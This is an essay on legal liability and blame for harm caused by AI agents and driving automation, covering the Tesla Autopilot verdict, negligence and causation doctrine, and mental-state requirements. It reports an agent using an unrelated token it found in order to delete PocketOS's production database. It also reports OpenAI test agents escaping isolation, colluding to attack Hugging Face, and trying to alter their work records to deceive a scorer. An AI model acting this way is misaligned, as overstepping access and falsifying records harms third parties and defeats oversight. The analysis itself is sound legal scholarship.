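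The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida records that McGee had a clear view of the intersection for at least 1,000 feet and admitted that nothing had prevented him from avoiding the crash. He had pressed the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's 45-mile-per-hour limit on that road. He knew that he, not the car, was responsible for detecting stop signs, but he believed the car would stop for a parked vehicle.

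The car had detected the stop sign, a pedestrian and the SUV but gave no warning and did not brake. Tesla stated in its manual that Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, was only for highways and limited-access roads, but let drivers use it on roads like this one. Tesla also had evidence that McGee was a poor supervisor. In three months of ownership, he had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattention. He often responded by pulling over, putting the car into park and back into drive, and turning Autopilot back on. Tesla recorded this but did not significantly restrict his use of the system.

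In August 2025, the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict* (2025), a law firm's analysis, puts the losses of Benavides Leon's parents at $59 million, and Tesla's motion challenging the verdict (2025) puts Angulo's at $70 million. Tesla's shares of these losses were $19.5 million and $23.1 million, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant, not compensate a victim. Tesla therefore owed about $243 million, although the jury had found McGee twice as much at fault.

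Tesla argued that McGee alone had caused the crash and that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented it. The plaintiffs had said that Tesla should have blocked Autopilot on unsuitable roads, monitored drivers with a camera and made the car brake for obstacles outside its lane. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, objects that making cars brake for obstacles outside their lane would make them more likely to brake for nonexistent hazards and cause other collisions.

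Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026), and Tesla appealed. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, which would reduce them to about $128 million. The appeal was still pending in August 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce.

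The division of fault matches practical control fairly well. McGee had the better chance of avoiding the crash in the last five seconds. Tesla could have acted earlier, and it had the strikeout records. The evidence on causation is less clear, because the plaintiffs' own experts accepted that McGee might have crashed without Autopilot, as other drivers had at the same intersection.

The $200 million in punitive damages is harder to assess in terms of control. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that punishing Tesla makes no sense when the jury found the driver primarily responsible. But a manufacturer may have done something seriously wrong even if the driver was more at fault for the crash. Whether Tesla's conduct was bad enough to justify punishment is one of the issues on appeal.

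A company that can see its supervisors approving nearly everything its AI agents propose has evidence that supervision isn't working. If it changes nothing, it has less excuse for blaming only the next supervisor who misses something.

### Experiments on blame

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked people about hypothetical crashes in which a human and a machine shared control of a car that killed a pedestrian. When only one had made an error, participants blamed that one more, whether human or machine. When both had made errors, participants blamed the human more. The researchers warned that juries might therefore be too lenient towards faulty automation.

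The Benavides jury also assigned more fault to the driver, but it still imposed heavy punitive damages on the company. Jurors who hear weeks of evidence about a company may judge it differently from people who read a short description of a crash.

*In the loop, out of sync*, a 2026 conference abstract, reports two online experiments with 780 participants in total. Everyone read about a hospital AI system that wrongly gave a patient low priority, after which the patient died. They then rated the responsibility of the AI system, the nurse who operated it, the IT staff who designed it and the hospital board that commissioned it.

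The first experiment had 260 participants in three groups. Each group read a different version, with the nurse in the loop (authorising the decision), on the loop (able to intervene) or out of the loop. Participants rated the nurse's responsibility about the same in the first two versions, but ratings in the third differed by more than 1.39 standard deviations, which is very large. Ratings of the IT staff and the board also differed in the third version, by more than 0.73 standard deviations. Ratings of the AI system hardly changed.

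The second experiment, with 520 participants, also varied whether the system met the tracking and tracing conditions for meaningful human control. This had no detectable effect on ratings of the nurse, but it did affect ratings of the IT staff and the board. The researchers conclude that design failures shift blame towards the people higher up. They call the effect pronounced, but it accounted for about 2% of the variation in ratings for the IT staff and 3% for the board, which is fairly small by the usual standards.

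If these results hold more generally, a supervisor can't count on bad design as an excuse. People may blame the managers more without blaming the supervisor less. They may also treat a supervisor who could only interrupt the system much like one who approved its decision, even though the two had different opportunities to prevent the harm.

The participants were laypeople responding to a single story, and their ratings can't establish who deserves blame. The researchers have since tested more scenarios, with 3,700 participants in total, but the abstract doesn't give those results. The story also involves one decision about one patient, while a supervisor of an agent may have to answer for one action among thousands. People might judge that supervisor more leniently if they understood how many actions there were to check, but neither this study nor the one on shared driving tested that.

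### The PocketOS deletion

Nobody at PocketOS seems to have decided to let an agent delete the company's live data. The agent used an access token meant for adding and removing web domains. According to a summary on bubbles.town, it went looking for a token after hitting a problem with its login credentials, and found this one in a file unrelated to its task. The token could also be used to delete storage volumes, which The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"* says PocketOS hadn't realised.

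Several parties could have prevented the loss. Railway, the cloud company, could have limited the token's permissions or required confirmation before a deletion. Cursor could have stopped its agent from using credentials that nobody had given it for the task. PocketOS could have kept the token out of the agent's reach and stored a recent backup elsewhere. Once the agent had sent the command, its supervisor could do almost nothing.

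Crane, the founder of PocketOS, gives the fullest first-hand account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, criticising Cursor, Railway and an industry that "markets AI safety faster than it ships it". The version posted on X under the name lifeof_jer blames "systemic failures" at two vendors and describes a written "confession" in which the agent listed the safety rules it had broken.

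This account is valuable but not neutral, since PocketOS had to answer to its own customers. The Verge advises caution because some of the details come from the agent. The confession also makes a good story with the machine as the culprit, which can draw attention away from the companies that set its permissions. The AI Incident Database records that Railway improved its safeguards afterwards, so Railway was able to provide at least part of the remedy.

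PocketOS is therefore not a clear example of a moral crumple zone. No individual supervisor took the blame, and the deployer publicly blamed its suppliers. This may be partly because the founder told the story first. At Three Mile Island, early news reports relied on press releases from the plant's managers and public officials, and in Tempe the police chief gave an opinion within days. If an employee had started the PocketOS agent and the company had announced that "an employee's error" had deleted the database, the public might have seen the same incident very differently. Amazon's description of its Kiro outage as "user error" is closer to the pattern Elish describes.

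### When accepting the job makes blame fair

The idea of a moral crumple zone can seem too generous to supervisors. The Tempe driver took a paid job that consisted largely of watching the road. A lifeguard who looks at a phone while a swimmer drowns is still at fault, even if the pool should have had two lifeguards. People are paid to supervise because things go wrong, and there would be little point in paying them if they could always blame the system.

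This is a good reason to blame supervisors who don't do what they could have done, but it doesn't show that people who accept a job are to blame for every failure the job description covers. Accepting the job could make them responsible for all of those failures only if the terms were fair.

Supervisors need to know what they are agreeing to, including how the system tends to fail and how hard it will be to stay alert. Uber acknowledged that it had underestimated how hard the work would be for its test drivers. If the company didn't understand the job, its drivers could hardly have given informed agreement to it. They still knew they shouldn't look at a phone, so the driver's agreement covered that lapse but not Uber's decision to remove the second driver.

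The job must also be one that a normally careful person can do. Elish cites decades of research showing that people become less aware as automation increases, and that their skills decline with disuse. Google's self-driving car programme concluded that it couldn't reasonably solve this problem, so it moved away from designs that depend on a human taking over in difficult situations. An employer that knows about such research and still relies on constant human attention is asking for something few people can provide.

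Passi and Singh recommend that organisations assign oversight only when supervisors have the time, training, authority and expertise to intervene meaningfully. Supervisors also need to be able to refuse the role, or report that it has become impossible, without losing their jobs. Otherwise, their acceptance is weak evidence of what they can fairly be held responsible for, because they may have agreed only to keep their jobs.

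In the delivery example, the company pays the manager for 8 hours of supervision a week, but a full review would take 100 hours. A manager who approved the 60 flagged actions without reading them would deserve blame for any harm that a proper reading would have prevented. A manager who reviewed them carefully and spent the remaining time on sensible checks would have done what the company paid for, even if the vaccines spoiled.

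Paying the manager more would not change this. A company can pay someone to take on a financial risk, as it pays an insurer, so a well-paid liability sponge might be getting a fair deal. But extra pay doesn't give the manager another 92 hours, and the manager still wouldn't deserve blame for missing an action they had no time to check.

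## Negligence and the careful supervisor

A manager who checks everything there is time to check may deserve no blame for the ruined vaccines, but the clinic has still lost $200,000. It has no contract with the freight company, so it would probably sue in negligence. To recover anything, it would have to show that the defendant owed it a duty to take care, fell short of that duty, and thereby caused a foreseeable kind of harm. American courts require the injured party to show that its claim is more than 50% likely to be true, according to Lawfare, and English courts use the same standard for civil claims.

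### The elements in the delivery example

The freight company almost certainly owed the clinic a duty of care, because it was carrying the clinic's property and could easily damage it through carelessness. The manager might owe a similar duty personally, though the clinic would gain little by suing someone who probably can't pay. The clinic's case for a duty is stronger because it owned the vaccines. A court would have been more reluctant to recognise a duty if the clinic had lost only the income from cancelled appointments.

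The developer's duty is harder to establish. *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, describes a hospital that uses an AI system to diagnose patients. One company supplied the underlying model, another prepared the data for adapting it, and a third wrote the surrounding software. The hospital can stop using the system at any time but had little control over its design. The data company has never dealt with a patient but may have greatly influenced the diagnoses. The Law Commission finds it unclear what duty each of them owes the patient. Courts have held before that a company can owe a duty to people it never dealt with directly. In *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), the claim was against the maker of a bottle of ginger beer, rather than the café that sold it, and the court held that the maker owed a duty of care to the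 woman who said she found a snail inside.

Breach means falling short of the care a reasonable person would have taken in the defendant's position. A manager who did their best may still be in breach, because a court compares them with a competent freight manager who has the same job and the same 8 hours. The company made more choices than the manager for a court to examine, including which agent to use, what that agent may do without asking and how many hours of supervision to pay for.

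The clinic also has to show that it would have kept its vaccines but for the breach. Suppose the manager approved all 60 flagged actions without reading them. That would be careless, but the vaccine route wasn't among them, so reading them carefully would have made no difference. The clinic would lose its case even though the manager had been negligent.

Finally, the harm has to be of a kind that a reasonable person would have foreseen. Any freight company knows that refrigerated cargo can spoil. But the company might argue that nobody could have foreseen an AI agent choosing this depot on this day for reasons nobody can reconstruct.

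### Foreseeing the kind of harm

The Law Commission considers a similar defence in the case of a household robot that injures an infant while cleaning. Its makers tested it thoroughly and designed it to recognise people and avoid hurting them. Nobody can tell whether it mistook the infant for rubbish or calculated that the house would stay cleaner if the infant couldn't make a mess. The Law Commission still regards the injury as foreseeable, because a robot that moves around the same rooms as an infant might hurt them. An injury can be foreseeable even if the risk is very small and nobody could have predicted exactly how it would happen.

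Courts settled this point long before AI. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen in Edinburgh left a manhole open and unattended, with paraffin lamps around it. An eight-year-old boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and the explosion burned him badly. The House of Lords allowed his claim because it was foreseeable that a child playing with a lamp would get burned, even though the explosion was not.

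This distinction keeps many claims about unpredictable agents from failing. The freight company only had to foresee that cold cargo might end up somewhere warm. Similarly, a business that leaves powerful credentials where an agent can reach them can foresee that it might lose data, even if it would not have guessed that the agent would find them in an unrelated file, as happened at PocketOS. Harm also becomes easier to foresee with experience. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* reports that if agents cause more hacking incidents, it could become easier to argue that the next one was foreseeable.

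The outcome still depends on how broadly a court describes the kind of harm. In *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing*, decided soon after *Hughes*, a lid slipped into a vat of molten chemicals at a factory. The factory's owners could have foreseen a splash, but the lid reacted with the liquid a minute or two later, and the eruption burned a worker. The Court of Appeal treated this as a different danger from splashing and rejected the claim. A lawyer for the freight company would likewise try to describe the harm as narrowly as possible.

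Abungu (2026) examines this choice of description for autonomous agents and proposes that courts use broad categories that favour injured people to decide whether a duty exists. Courts would still look closely at the facts when deciding breach and causation, so that liability did not spread too far.

The harm can also be described too broadly. The Law Commission observes that with AI, "unexpected outcomes are expected", and asks whether this makes every harm from an autonomous system foreseeable. If it does, foreseeability will hardly limit liability, and most cases will depend on breach. The makers of the household robot may well escape liability then, because they are not in breach if they took all reasonable precautions.

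### How much care is reasonable

The best-known test of reasonable care comes from an American case of 1947, *United States v. Carroll Towing*. A barge had broken loose in New York Harbor and sunk while its attendant was ashore, and the court had to decide whether the barge's owner should have kept someone aboard. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a person should take a precaution when

B < P × L

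where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the loss that it would prevent, and L is the size of that loss.

Suppose the delivery agent has a 1% chance each week of causing the $200,000 loss, which makes the expected loss $2,000 a week. The manager's time costs $50 an hour. The flagged actions are the harder decisions, so the manager spends 5 minutes on each instead of the 2 minutes an ordinary action needs. Reviewing all 60 takes 5 hours and costs $250. If the review halves the risk, it averts an expected loss of $1,000, so the manager has to do it.

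Reviewing the other 2,940 actions would take 98 hours and cost $4,900. Even if the manager caught every dangerous one, the review would avert only the remaining $1,000 of harm, so the manager isn't required to do it. The manager also doesn't have to spend the 3 hours left in the week on random checks, which would cover 90 actions, about 3% of the unflagged ones, and cost $150 to avert about $31 of harm.

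The manager isn't careless, because someone with 8 hours can't do 98 hours of reviewing. Nor is the company careless about how many hours it pays for if it declines to spend $4,900 to avert an expected loss of $1,000. If these are the only precautions available, the cargo's owners bear an expected loss of $1,000 a week even though everyone has taken reasonable care. The chance of at least one actual loss of this kind in a year is about 23%. The vaccines were lost through an unflagged action, so their loss was part of the risk that nobody had to prevent.

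Reviewing everything would be worth the cost if the agent had a 5% chance of causing the loss each week, or if a typical load were worth a million dollars. The loss would also be much larger if patients might receive the spoiled vaccines before anyone noticed.

In real cases, nobody knows the probability that a new agent will make a particular mistake, and a company that has never measured it can't do the calculation. American courts seldom put numbers into Hand's formula, and English courts weigh the same considerations without it. The conclusion that no one was careless also holds only for the precautions in the calculation, so the clinic's lawyers would look for a cheaper precaution that it left out.

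Hand's formula compares the total cost of a precaution with its total benefit, regardless of who pays and who benefits. Spending $4,900 to save $1,000 would be wasteful even if the clinic owned the freight company. That is a good reason not to require the full review, but it doesn't explain why the clinic, rather than the company that benefits from the agent, should bear the loss.

### The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement

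On 7 July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published a legal statement on how the law of England and Wales applies to harm from AI. The Ministry of Justice supports the Taskforce, and the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos chairs it (Fountain Court, *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms*, 2026). The statement covers only harm that nobody caused deliberately, according to a summary by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, who drafted it (*Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*). It doesn't bind the courts, but they may well follow it. Whittaker, who belonged to the expert group that advised the drafters, reports in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong* that courts and lawyers have widely cited the Taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities.

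The Taskforce defines AI as "a technology that is autonomous". Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) explains that autonomy here covers outputs that are unpredictable from the inputs, opaque reasoning and limited user control over the output. The definition therefore includes much of what deprives a supervisor of practical control.

Even so, the Taskforce thinks existing law is mostly adequate. In a passage that Wiggin's *Liability for AI Harms* quotes, it sees "no conceptual reason" why courts can't apply negligence to failures of AI, and in many cases no practical difficulty either. A contract between the parties will usually decide who pays, so negligence is the main question when there is no contract, as with the clinic. The Taskforce also holds that nobody can be vicariously liable for what an AI system itself does.

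To decide whether a defendant breached their duty of care, a court may have to examine which AI system they used, how it was tested, whether they took reasonable steps to select it, and whether using AI was reasonable at all. Mandagere (2026), in *You could be liable for not using AI*, adds that industry guidance and expert witnesses will help set the standard. If a system learned its behaviour from data, its developers may not know how that behaviour arose, so a court would concentrate on the data they supplied and the tests they ran.

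The Taskforce accepts that a claim may fail if a reasonable programmer would have found it difficult to predict how the system failed. This is compatible with the rule that the mechanism of a harm needn't be foreseeable, because the two concern different elements of the claim. A company can foresee that an agent might damage cargo in some way and still have no reason to guard against a particular failure it couldn't have anticipated.

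The standard of care can also require someone to use AI. Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) cites the Taskforce's example of a radiologist who doesn't use an affordable system that is very good at finding tumours. If agents became much safer than human dispatchers, a freight company might have to justify keeping the dispatchers. This possible duty to use AI makes it harder to argue that choosing an agent was careless in itself.

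The usual test for causation is whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's conduct, and the Taskforce expects it to work in many AI cases. A defendant might argue that the agent's own decision broke the chain of causation. The Taskforce compares an autonomous AI system to a child, whose limited autonomy doesn't usually break the chain even when the child acts deliberately. On that view, the freight company couldn't escape liability just by arguing that the agent chose the depot.

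Enyo Law reports that a careless user, or the developer of an application with a narrow purpose, is likely to be liable for foreseeable harm in many circumstances. The developer of a general-purpose model is less likely to be liable if someone further down the supply chain uses it in an unforeseeable way. But developers and deployers are liable for what a system does autonomously unless that kind of act was unforeseeable. This depends on what the system can do, how autonomous it is, and how much supervision it received or should have received. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports that the Taskforce also links greater autonomy to greater developer liability.

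In one of the Taskforce's examples, the developer of a system for reading medical scans may owe patients a duty if it knew, or should have known, that errors were likely, that they would cause harm, and that radiologists would find them hard to detect. A developer therefore can't always rely on a human supervisor as protection. If the delivery agent's developer knew that the agent tended to ignore unwritten constraints and flagged only 2% of its actions, the developer also had reason to know that the customer's manager would probably miss the resulting errors.

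The Taskforce's confidence is mainly about whether courts can reach an answer, and that answer may be that the clinic gets nothing. Enyo Law describes the general rule that whoever suffers a loss bears it when no contract or special regime applies and nobody is at fault.

### Losses that careful people leave behind

The Law Commission is more worried than the Taskforce about "liability gaps", cases in which no person or company is legally liable for harm from an AI system. It thinks autonomous systems make such gaps possible but not certain. It points out that the law has never compensated every harm, so a gap justifies reform only if it defeats the purposes for which courts impose liability. Its paper proposes no reforms.

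For instance, a developer may test a medical system fully without detecting a bias in its data, and doctors who follow the system in good faith may then harm a patient. The Law Commission says everyone in this case might seem to have acted reasonably. Even if a court could apply negligence law to the case without conceptual difficulty, as the Taskforce expects, the patient could go without compensation.

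Selbst (2020), in *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, argues that this will happen regularly. The paper is about tools that recommend a decision to a doctor or a financial adviser, not agents that act for themselves. Such tools are useful because they find patterns that people can't. But when a recommendation is surprising, the user may be unable to tell whether it is an error or an insight. Users also have limited time and attention. A court can't hold them liable for harm that greater care would not have prevented, so the errors become "statistical certainties" in the technology instead of anyone's fault. Nobody is then liable to the patients who are harmed, even though everybody knew the tool would harm some.

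Part of this argument fits agents badly. Anyone at the company who looked would have seen that vaccines shouldn't go through a warm depot, without having to understand an obscure statistical pattern. Selbst's point about limited capacity matters more here, because the manager had no time to look, though the result for the clinic is the same.

Selbst also notes that AI may reduce the total number of injuries and still leave injured people worse off. In the earlier example, the dispatchers ruin four refrigerated loads a year and the agent ruins one. If each load is worth $200,000 and the dispatchers are careless, the cargo owners lose $800,000 with the dispatchers but can recover all of it, because an employer pays for its employees' negligence. With the agent, they lose $200,000 and recover nothing if no human was careless. The agent then prevents three-quarters of the damage but raises the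 owners' uncompensated loss from zero to $200,000.

The same mistake has a different legal status depending on who makes it. A dispatcher who sends vaccines to a warm depot has probably been negligent, but an AI agent that does so can't be, because it owes nobody a duty. Selbst objects to letting professionals "disclaim their duties of care by buying a fancier computer" and pass responsibility to its manufacturer. In the delivery example, there might be no negligent manufacturer to pass it to, because the developer may have been careful too.

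Negligence law usually adapts to new technology as courts learn what careful use looks like. Selbst doubts it will adapt quickly enough to AI, because companies keep their systems secret, the systems change fast, and what counts as careful use varies by setting. He would at least require developers to make their systems transparent and interpretable. For an agent, this would help more with proving a claim than with preventing the harm, since the manager would still have 3,000 actions to check.

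Hawthorne's *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* (October 2026) raises a related doubt, saying that companies have to consider whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk that agents pose to third parties. Porcaro's *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way* (2026) also starts from a risk that nobody can fully mitigate. Weil's *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (2026) proposes changes to make AI companies answer for what their systems do.

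A remaining risk doesn't by itself show that negligence is inadequate. Careful drivers sometimes hit pedestrians, and few people conclude that courts can't handle road accidents. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) criticises scholars for treating AI as uniquely disruptive and notes that human decision-making is imperfect too. Ramakrishnan defends negligence, with qualifications, as a way of governing the developers of large general-purpose models, partly because it is flexible. There is more reason to doubt negligence when a company replaces people, who were often negligent when they made mistakes, with an AI agent, which never is. Unless a court found that using the agent was careless, the company would stop paying for such mistakes, and would save money even if the agent ruined more loads than the dispatchers had.

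### Fault in choosing and setting up the agent

The main reply to these worries is that somebody chose the agent and decided what it could do. Philosophers use the same point to argue against the responsibility gap. In law, it means the clinic should look for carelessness that occurred before the run began.

This works best for permissions, because restricting them is often cheap. Suppose the freight company could have changed its booking system to reject refrigerated loads at unrefrigerated depots. The change would cost $3,000 and last a year, or about $58 a week. If it removed 90% of the risk that remained after review of the flagged actions, it would avert an expected loss of $900 a week. The company should obviously have made the change. Causation is also easy to show, because the rule would have blocked the route whatever the agent's reasons for choosing it.

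The clinic in the example would therefore have a strong case against the freight company. The earlier calculation showed only that nobody had to read the other 2,940 actions, but not that the company had set up the agent with reasonable care.

Many real incidents resemble this one. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) uses the PocketOS deletion to argue that calling an agent "rogue" does not explain how it acquired the power to cause harm. Brinsa adds that Andrew Ferguson, chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, refuses to treat agents as independent actors. Limiting what the agent's access token could do would probably have taken far less work than recovering three months of reservations, but a court would still have to decide which company should have limited it.

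Hindsight makes this argument look stronger than it is. After the vaccines spoil, a rule about warm depots seems obvious. Beforehand, the company might have been able to list a hundred possible mistakes, each needing its own $3,000 rule. Guarding against all of them would have cost $300,000 a year, while the expected loss from the unflagged actions was about $52,000. A court has to ask whether this danger stood out from the others at the time. In the delivery example it did, because keeping cold cargo cold is an ordinary part of the freight business. A danger no one in the business had met before would not have stood out in this way.

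A company can also be careless in deciding to use an agent. It might ignore the developer's warnings, pick a product meant for a different job, or keep using an agent that has already misrouted several loads. The clinic's case then depends on what the company knew or could have found out.

The company may have been careless to run no tests, but the clinic couldn't show that ordinary testing would probably have saved the vaccines. In the example, the agent has a 1% chance of causing the loss in a week of 3,000 actions, which is about one dangerous decision in 300,000. If the company had tested it on 10,000 ordinary actions, it would have had only about a 3% chance of seeing the problem, and it would have needed roughly 208,000 for an even chance. The clinic would do better to argue that the company should have tested the agent on refrigerated loads, since a few dozen well-chosen cases might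 have revealed the fault.

The reply fails when the company has done all of this properly. Suppose it chose a well-tested agent, restricted it to suitable depots and reviewed every flagged action. One night the agent merges two bookings, and the label marking the vaccines as refrigerated disappears. The booking system accepts the shipment as an ordinary load. Nobody at the company or the developer had seen this failure before, and it hadn't appeared in any test.

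Not using the agent is also a precaution with a cost, which weakens any claim by the clinic that the company should have left the work to people. If the agent saves the company $10,000 a week in penalties for late deliveries and the remaining risk is $100 a week, giving it up would be a very expensive way to protect the cargo. The company's decision looks even more reasonable given that dispatchers ruined four loads a year. The Law Commission similarly says that the hospital in its example might be hard to call negligent if it used the diagnostic system as intended and otherwise acted reasonably.

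Knowing that some accident will happen eventually is not enough to make a company careless for deploying an AI agent. A company that runs a thousand trucks also knows that some of them will crash. If running a known risk were always negligent, a company would have to pay for all the harm it caused, however careful it had been. There may be good reasons for such a rule, but it would not be based on carelessness.

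So the reply from deployment covers harm caused by excessive permissions, missing barriers, ignored warnings and unsuitable uses. These may account for most of the harm that agents currently do, though nobody has counted. As companies get better at setting up their agents, the reply will cover a smaller share of the accidents that remain.

### Proving the claim

A claimant with a good case may still be unable to prove it. The clinic knows that its vaccines arrived warm, but the freight company has the instruction, the approval log and the agent's record, and the developer has the test results. According to the Law Commission, the clinic might need expensive expert evidence, and the experts might not get the data they need if the developer protects it as a trade secret. Even with full access, they may be unable to say why the model produced a particular output. Li, in *The New Liability Surface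 of AI Agents*, adds that an agent's audit trail can be thin and that the same input may not produce the same result twice.

How much the model's opacity matters depends on the alleged fault. The clinic can show that the company should have blocked warm depots without explaining the agent's choice. It needs the route, the depot's temperature and evidence that the rule was feasible. But it can't show that the developer trained the model badly without connecting something in the training to this one decision. Opacity therefore protects developers more than it protects companies that set up their agents carelessly. The Justice Speakers Institute makes the general point that courts already deal with complicated causes, such as chemical exposures and the side effects of medicines, and require evidence of a probable cause rather than a perfect explanation.

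The Taskforce suggests that experts could fill some of the gaps by experiment. Suppose the clinic says the manager should have told the agent to keep cold cargo cold. Experts recreate the situation and run the agent several hundred times with the instruction and several hundred times without it. The agent picks the warm depot in 30% of runs without the instruction and 3% with it. The instruction would have prevented nine in ten dangerous choices, so its absence probably caused the loss.

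If the instruction reduced the figure only to 20%, it would have prevented one in three losses. The clinic would then lose the case, because the agent would probably have picked the warm depot anyway, even though leaving out the instruction made the loss 50% more likely. The experiment also requires the original inputs and the same version of the model, so nobody can run it if the company didn't save the inputs or the developer has withdrawn the model.

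English courts have ways of helping claimants in this position, and Mandagere describes how the Taskforce would apply them. When a defendant's own breach has made something hard to prove, a court can judge the claimant's evidence generously and the defendant's critically. The Court of Appeal did this in *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet Company* (2010), where an employer had failed to measure the noise on its ships and a seaman had lost his hearing. A court might treat a developer the same way if it failed to record inputs it should have recorded. But this helps only if there was a duty to keep the record. If reasonable companies don't yet log every step of an agent's work, the absence of a log isn't a breach, and the court has no reason to favour the clinic's evidence because of it.

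Another possibility comes from *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), a case about mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes. Scientists could not determine which employer's asbestos had caused the disease, so the House of Lords allowed the claimants to succeed by showing that each employer had materially increased the risk. The Taskforce thinks the opacity of AI might lead a court to take a similar approach. This would help the clinic whose experiment produced 30% and 20%, but it would considerably extend an exception that English courts have kept narrow.

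The Taskforce also sees no reason why courts couldn't apply the principle of "material contribution" to AI. Mandagere explains that this covers cases where several defendants were negligent and the damage would not have happened without their combined conduct, but no single defendant can be shown to have been a necessary cause. The principle might help a claimant if the developer had hidden a known fault and the freight company had given the agent excessive permissions, but it doesn't help a claimant who can't show that anyone was negligent.

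None of these doctrines covers the cost of experts. Suppose lawyers and experts would cost the clinic $120,000 and it had an even chance of winning $200,000. In the United States, where each side usually pays its own costs, the clinic would lose $20,000 on average by suing. A patient with a $5,000 loss would have even less reason to sue. Enyo Law advises lawyers to consider early what evidence exists and how to preserve it, including audit logs and documents about testing. But an injured outsider may not learn that an agent was involved until some of that evidence has been lost.

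The easiest evidence to obtain tends to concern the supervisor. An approval log contains the manager's name and the time of each click, and 60 approvals in four minutes were obviously careless. The clinic needs internal documents and someone who can explain them to show that the company gave the agent too much authority. The log might persuade a court that the manager was negligent, but it wouldn't win the clinic its $200,000, because the manager was never asked to approve the vaccine route.

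## Wrongs that require intent when no human meant the act

A court can find someone negligent without knowing what they were thinking. But for most serious crimes, and some civil wrongs such as fraud, a prosecutor or claimant has to prove that the defendant had a particular state of mind. This is difficult when an AI agent chooses a harmful method that no person had in mind.

Suppose the freight manager's agent finds a depot fully booked, gets hold of a password for a rival carrier's booking system, logs in and cancels some of the rival's slots. A human dispatcher who did this would probably have committed a crime. Whether the manager has committed one depends largely on what the manager was thinking when the agent started work.

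### Four states of mind

The Model Penal Code, a 1962 template that many American states have drawn on, distinguishes four states of mind:

- **Intention:** the manager wanted the agent to get into the rival's system.
- **Knowledge:** the manager only wanted free slots, but was practically certain that the agent would break in to get them.
- **Recklessness:** the manager had seen the agent try other companies' passwords the week before, recognised a serious risk that it would do so again, and ran it anyway without a good reason.
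- **Negligence:** the manager never thought about the risk but should have, because a reasonable freight manager would have.

Only negligence can be proved without showing what the manager actually had in mind, but courts treat some deliberate ignorance as knowledge. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), the US Supreme Court described a wilfully blind person as someone who believes a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoids confirming it. A manager who stopped opening the agent's records because they suspected it was using stolen passwords might fit this description, but one who had no time to open them would not.

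### Why agents strain the mental element more than negligence

Someone who breaks into a computer with ordinary software chooses the method and intends the break-in. When an employee does this for a company, the employee has the intent, and American courts can often attribute the crime to the company if the employee was doing their job and meant at least partly to benefit it. An AI agent also chooses the method, but it isn't a legal person, so the law has no guilty mind to attribute to anyone. The manager intended only to reduce late deliveries. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) similarly says that "rogue" agents may have no malicious purpose and may just be pursuing their assigned goal by methods nobody authorised.

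Negligence is easier to apply because a claimant can look for an earlier mistake, such as giving the agent too many permissions. A prosecutor can also look at earlier decisions, but must connect them to the wrong itself. Carelessly giving an agent access to passwords is not the same as intending it to break into a rival's system.

The mental element can also discourage supervision. A manager who reads the records, sees a warning sign and carries on may be reckless, while one who reads nothing may be only negligent. The rule on wilful blindness doesn't fully solve this, because it applies only to people who already suspect something. A company could avoid knowledge that might make it liable by giving its supervisors too little time to read the records.

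### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs an online platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI gave its account in a technical report the following month. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can exploit security flaws in software supplied for the purpose. OpenAI had tried to isolate the test from the internet and had switched off some safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' full abilities. An internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release carried out most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the rest.

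Agents reached the internet on 8 July and compromised parts of Hugging Face's live systems between 11 and 13 July. They ran code on 41 of the server processes that handle datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) reports that Hugging Face described about 17,000 actions taken with little or no human direction.

OpenAI says the agents were trying to pass the test. Some of the test's tasks may have been impossible, since no model had ever solved 198 of the 898. Those unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed with one another.

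METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside the scope of their tasks, but took part anyway. They also looked for ways to alter the records of their work, because they wrongly believed the test's automated scorer would check how they had obtained their answers.

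If 700 people had written this reasoning and then tried to hide what they had done, a prosecutor would have strong evidence of intent. But the agents' reasoning isn't evidence of what any human intended, and no court can convict the agents.

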